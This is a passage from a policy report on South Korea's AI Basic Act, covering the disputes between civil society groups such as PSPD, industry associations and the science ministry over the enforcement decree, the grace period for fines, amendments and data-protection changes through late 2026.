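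The groups wanted the state to enforce AI rules independently of the science ministry and its industrial policy. They cited the Korea Communications Commission, which had been preparing guidelines to protect users of AI services until the science ministry objected. They feared that the bodies responsible for fair hiring, workplace safety, competition and personal data would also hold back if industrial interests governed all AI regulation. This one case does not prove that they would, but it is more specific than the four groups' earlier complaint that the ministry favoured industry.

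They also objected that the Act did not guarantee a sufficient explanation or a remedy to people affected by AI, such as a rejected job applicant, a citizen refused a benefit, a student given an inexplicable grade or a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis. The groups called for an independent body to handle such cases. They also wanted South Korea to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which asks states to give affected people information and let them complain to an authority.

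The groups also demanded a public register of every AI system in government, compulsory human rights impact assessments when public bodies buy AI, and a legal ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public places. In support of the ban, they pointed out that soldiers had used local governments' CCTV centres to view the Speaker's residence during the martial law crisis.

The groups argued that the government could not leave existing problems to companies' goodwill and self-regulation.

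Lee Jae Myung won the election after promising full support for AI development. Later in June, PSPD, Jinbonet, Minbyun and two other organisations objected to the new government's policy of putting AI promotion first, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). They repeated several of the April demands and asked for controls on military AI, which the Act exempts. Lee had not yet announced detailed policies, so the groups were criticising the government's priorities rather than a particular measure.

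### The draft enforcement decree

Lee's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had suggested a minimal set of standards at the 2024 hearing, when he was head of LG's AI research institute. His ministry, which had to write the enforcement decree, released a first draft in September 2025 and held a formal consultation from 12 November to 22 December.

Much of the dispute was about which systems would count as high-impact. The Act lists ten sectors and lets the government add more by decree, but Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that the draft added none. Under the ministry's guidelines, surveillance technology would generally fall outside the category unless it directly threatened life or physical safety. Lee's example was the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel deployed at its Dangjin plant in August, which critics saw as a way to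 monitor workers. The guidelines seem narrower here than the Act, whose definition also covers significant effects on fundamental rights.

The draft also classed hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to make decisions about people as "users", with no duty to explain their use of it. The four groups had warned about this gap in October 2024.

CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, also wanted clearer roles. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers, and to define a user as the final recipient of an AI product rather than a business that builds AI into its own service. That would exclude some businesses, but a hospital that only bought a diagnostic tool might still count as a user.

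The National Human Rights Commission published its opinion on the draft on 21 December. Eight days later, 15 organisations, including all four groups, published *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), urging the government to accept the opinion in full.

The Commission wanted the decree to define the high-impact areas in detail and to include at least some systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. This was a more modest demand than a ban. The Commission also asked for provisions to protect affected persons, and for human rights experts to take part in impact assessments and sit on the National AI Strategy Committee, which steers government AI policy.

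On national security, the draft let the intelligence chief, the defence minister and the police chief decide which systems to exempt from the Act. The Commission wanted the exemptions narrowed and reviewed by the strategy committee. The draft confirmed much of Kim Yong-min's 2024 warning to the judiciary committee that the government would set the limits of the exemption itself.

Other recommendations would have required more of companies. The draft applied the safety duties for very large systems only to those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The 15 organisations said no system in South Korea had reached that level, and the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. It also wanted companies to keep records on high-impact AI for ten years instead of five, to repeat impact assessments before major changes to a system, and to be required to cooperate rather than only to make an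 effort to do so.

The 15 organisations argued that the draft relaxed the responsibilities of the state and industry beyond what the Act allowed. Their clearest example was a set of exceptions to the ministry's power to investigate companies. The Commission wanted these exceptions deleted because the Act did not authorise them. The argument is weaker for the list of high-impact sectors, since the Act permits the government to add sectors but does not require it to.

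The Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry association, told the ministry on the last day of the consultation that the draft added obligations. Both complaints can be true, because a long decree can add paperwork in one place and exceptions in another.

The organisations also criticised the ministry for holding an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the consultation closed. They inferred that the session was mainly for industry, but conceded that they did not know what the participants had discussed.

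### The grace period for fines

Article 43 of the Act provides for administrative fines, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text. When the science ministry announced the draft decree in 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year before imposing any fines, and said it would use the time to help companies meet their obligations. The first fines could therefore come on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Lee reported that the government wanted to "prioritise promotion over regulation".

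The ministry seems to have set the grace period itself, using its discretion over fines, as no article of the Act is known to provide for the delay. If so, the ministry could extend the period without asking the National Assembly, and its promise of "at least" a year leaves room for that.

The Act's duties have applied since January 2026 and only the fines are delayed, though the timing resembles "allow first, regulate later". The delay makes little difference to companies that neglect risk management, because they could be fined only after disobeying a ministry order.

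PSPD and the other signatories did not mention the grace period in their December statement. They are not known to have called it a return of the allow-first principle, although the comparison would have been obvious.

The ministry's case for patience has some merit because companies still lack detailed instructions. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March 2026 and another on the safety of high-performance AI in July, but had finalised neither by 29 October, according to Park Dong-hae's Busan Ilbo report *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). It would be unfair to fine a company for missing a standard the government has not settled. But the ministry is responsible for settling it, so companies are benefiting from a delay the ministry has prolonged.

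### The action plan and the Act's first day

PSPD came closest to repeating its earlier argument against the clause in January 2026, in response to a draft national action plan for AI. The National AI Strategy Committee had asked for comments on the draft, and 17 organisations sent the committee a 41-page opinion on 4 January. They presented the opinion at PSPD's hall on 8 January, where Lee Ji-eun of PSPD's Public Interest Law Center spoke about deregulation and other PSPD staff covered health, welfare and defence.

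In their notice of the event, *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개* (2026), the organisations objected that the plan assumed the government would introduce AI in every field, although nobody had yet solved the problems of error, bias and opacity. They also accused the committee of using the term "regulatory innovation" for new laws that would let certain AI companies use personal information and government records in their original form. The organisations wanted companies to be more accountable and affected people to have rights and remedies. According to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026), they also feared that a larger role for the National Intelligence Service would expand surveillance.

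The committee's final plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (February 2026), kept "AI regulatory innovation" as one of its twelve strategic areas. PSPD is not known to have issued a separate statement when the Act took effect on 22 January.

### Industry's opposite complaint

While PSPD and its allies thought the Act did too little, companies and their supporters thought it regulated too much. In September 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published Kim Sejin and Hodan Omaar's *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). The paper praised the Act's provisions on data, training and industrial clusters, but argued that its regulatory part misjudged the risks of AI. It said the computing threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category would produce paperwork rather than real accountability.

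This criticism is somewhat persuasive where a company can meet a duty by filing a document. It is less persuasive about the computing threshold, since the 15 organisations said no Korean system was large enough to meet it. Kim and Omaar wanted the Assembly to restructure the Act, while PSPD's coalitions wanted it to add duties backed by remedies.

The Federation of Korean Industries made more practical objections in October 2026, when it sent the science ministry 19 requests on behalf of its members. Park Dong-hae reported that the federation wanted different rules for AI that a company uses only internally, provided the system is not high-impact. It also wanted a narrower definition of generative AI, because the current wording might force companies to label the output of software that only calculates a score or probability.

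Some of the federation's requests resemble those of its critics. It wanted the law to divide duties between developers and the businesses that use their systems, as the four groups had asked in October 2024. It also complained that developers need only try to give those businesses information, and called for a binding duty to provide material on risk management, explanations and user protection. The Human Rights Commission had likewise asked for this duty to try to be replaced with a duty to cooperate.

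The federation and PSPD's coalitions disagree about who should see how companies meet their duties on high-impact AI. The Act's rules require companies to publish this information. The federation wanted to replace publication with disclosure to business customers, arguing that much of the material was sensitive technical information. That change would give employers more information about the hiring tools they use and leave rejected applicants with less.

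### Amendments to the Act

The National Assembly passed the first substantial amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. The amendment came into force on 21 July 2026. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), it requires public bodies to give AI products and services priority consideration and supports people who are vulnerable in their use of AI. This support partly meets the April 2025 demand for action on unequal access. The purchasing rule encourages public bodies to adopt AI, whereas the 30 groups had wanted them to assess its effect on human rights before buying it.

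Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* that legislators introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party proposed the one closest to PSPD's demands. It would add AI that strongly influences job placement, work allocation or personnel management to the high-impact list. The list now covers hiring but not most decisions about existing workers. Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party proposed compulsory security reviews before public bodies use AI, but these would not test for bias.

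The two legislators whose 2024 bills had contained the allow-first clause also proposed amendments. Kim Sung-won wanted the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Woo-young wanted to exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. As Ahn describes them, neither proposal would restore the clause.

### The coalition behind the November forum

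In late March 2026, civil society organisations formed the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights described it as an alliance of environmental, women's and digital rights organisations that focused mainly on the AI Basic Act. Chang complained that the science ministry and its agencies were reviewing AI's impact on basic rights behind closed doors, without consulting the Human Rights Commission.

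PSPD's membership is unconfirmed. It took part in the earlier joint statements and would be a natural member, but no known list of members includes it. Chang's criticisms are not PSPD's.

The coalition held a forum in Seoul on 6 November 2026. The Digital Justice Network's announcement, *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026), listed talks on AI technology and policy, followed by parallel discussions on the public interest and on accountability. The organisers hoped to identify common tasks for civil society. No list of demands from the forum is known.

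### Proposals close to the allow-first rule

No known proposal in 2026 would add an allow-first article to the AI Basic Act. On the day of the forum, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다*). The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, told the meeting that ministries would build their own laws around the Act, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026). The Act's gaps therefore matter more, because other ministries may copy its treatment of affected persons.

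The Act supports the regulatory sandbox. When state-funded research leads to a product that combines AI with another technology, the government must actively support temporary permits and trial exemptions under the ICT convergence act, which has contained the allow-first principle since 2018. But Kwon Eun-gu stresses in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026) that an exemption covers only the rules specified in it, the company remains liable for damage, and the authorities can stop a dangerous trial.

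Kwon, a patent attorney at Hwawoo, also points out that the people affected have not applied to take part. In May 2026 the science ministry allowed a trial of an AI system that records video in hospital trauma rooms, where many patients are unconscious. The public benefit may be considerable, but patients learn about the recording only afterwards, which is also when the hospital asks for consent. The hospital must remove identifying details.

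Parliament loosened the rules on personal information more generally on 20 August 2026. Under the amended law, companies may use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI if anonymised or pseudonymised data is inadequate and the project serves a public interest. They must take extra precautions and obtain the privacy regulator's approval. The approval requirement makes the law quite different from an allow-first rule, but the law still moves towards the use of original data, which PSPD and 16 other organisations had opposed in January. Before the amendment passed, Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the plan abandoned core principles of data protection.

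The airport facial recognition case shows why PSPD's coalitions emphasize redress. Campaigners took it to the Constitutional Court, but had to prove that the project had used the complainants' own data, which the state refused to confirm. According to Chang, the court dismissed the complaint in early 2026 because the government had already ended the project. The companies kept the intellectual property they had developed from it.

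The broadcasting and communications regulator is preparing a separate AI user-protection act, which might make some claims easier. The science ministry had opposed user guidelines from the regulator's predecessor. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* on a public discussion of the act's outline on 30 November. If an AI agent acted without the user's confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume that the company was at fault. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer on the panel, wanted to go further by making companies keep chat records and prove that they had not caused the harm.

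Industry speakers warned of overlapping rules. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer for the Korean AI company Wrtn, suggested that companies first follow voluntary standards and that the state then identify what needs legislation. This resembles the reasoning behind the allow-first clause, but Ko was speaking about one proposed law, not calling for a general right to release AI products. PSPD's position on the proposal is not known. The outline is designed for users of AI services, so it may do little for other affected persons, such as job applicants.
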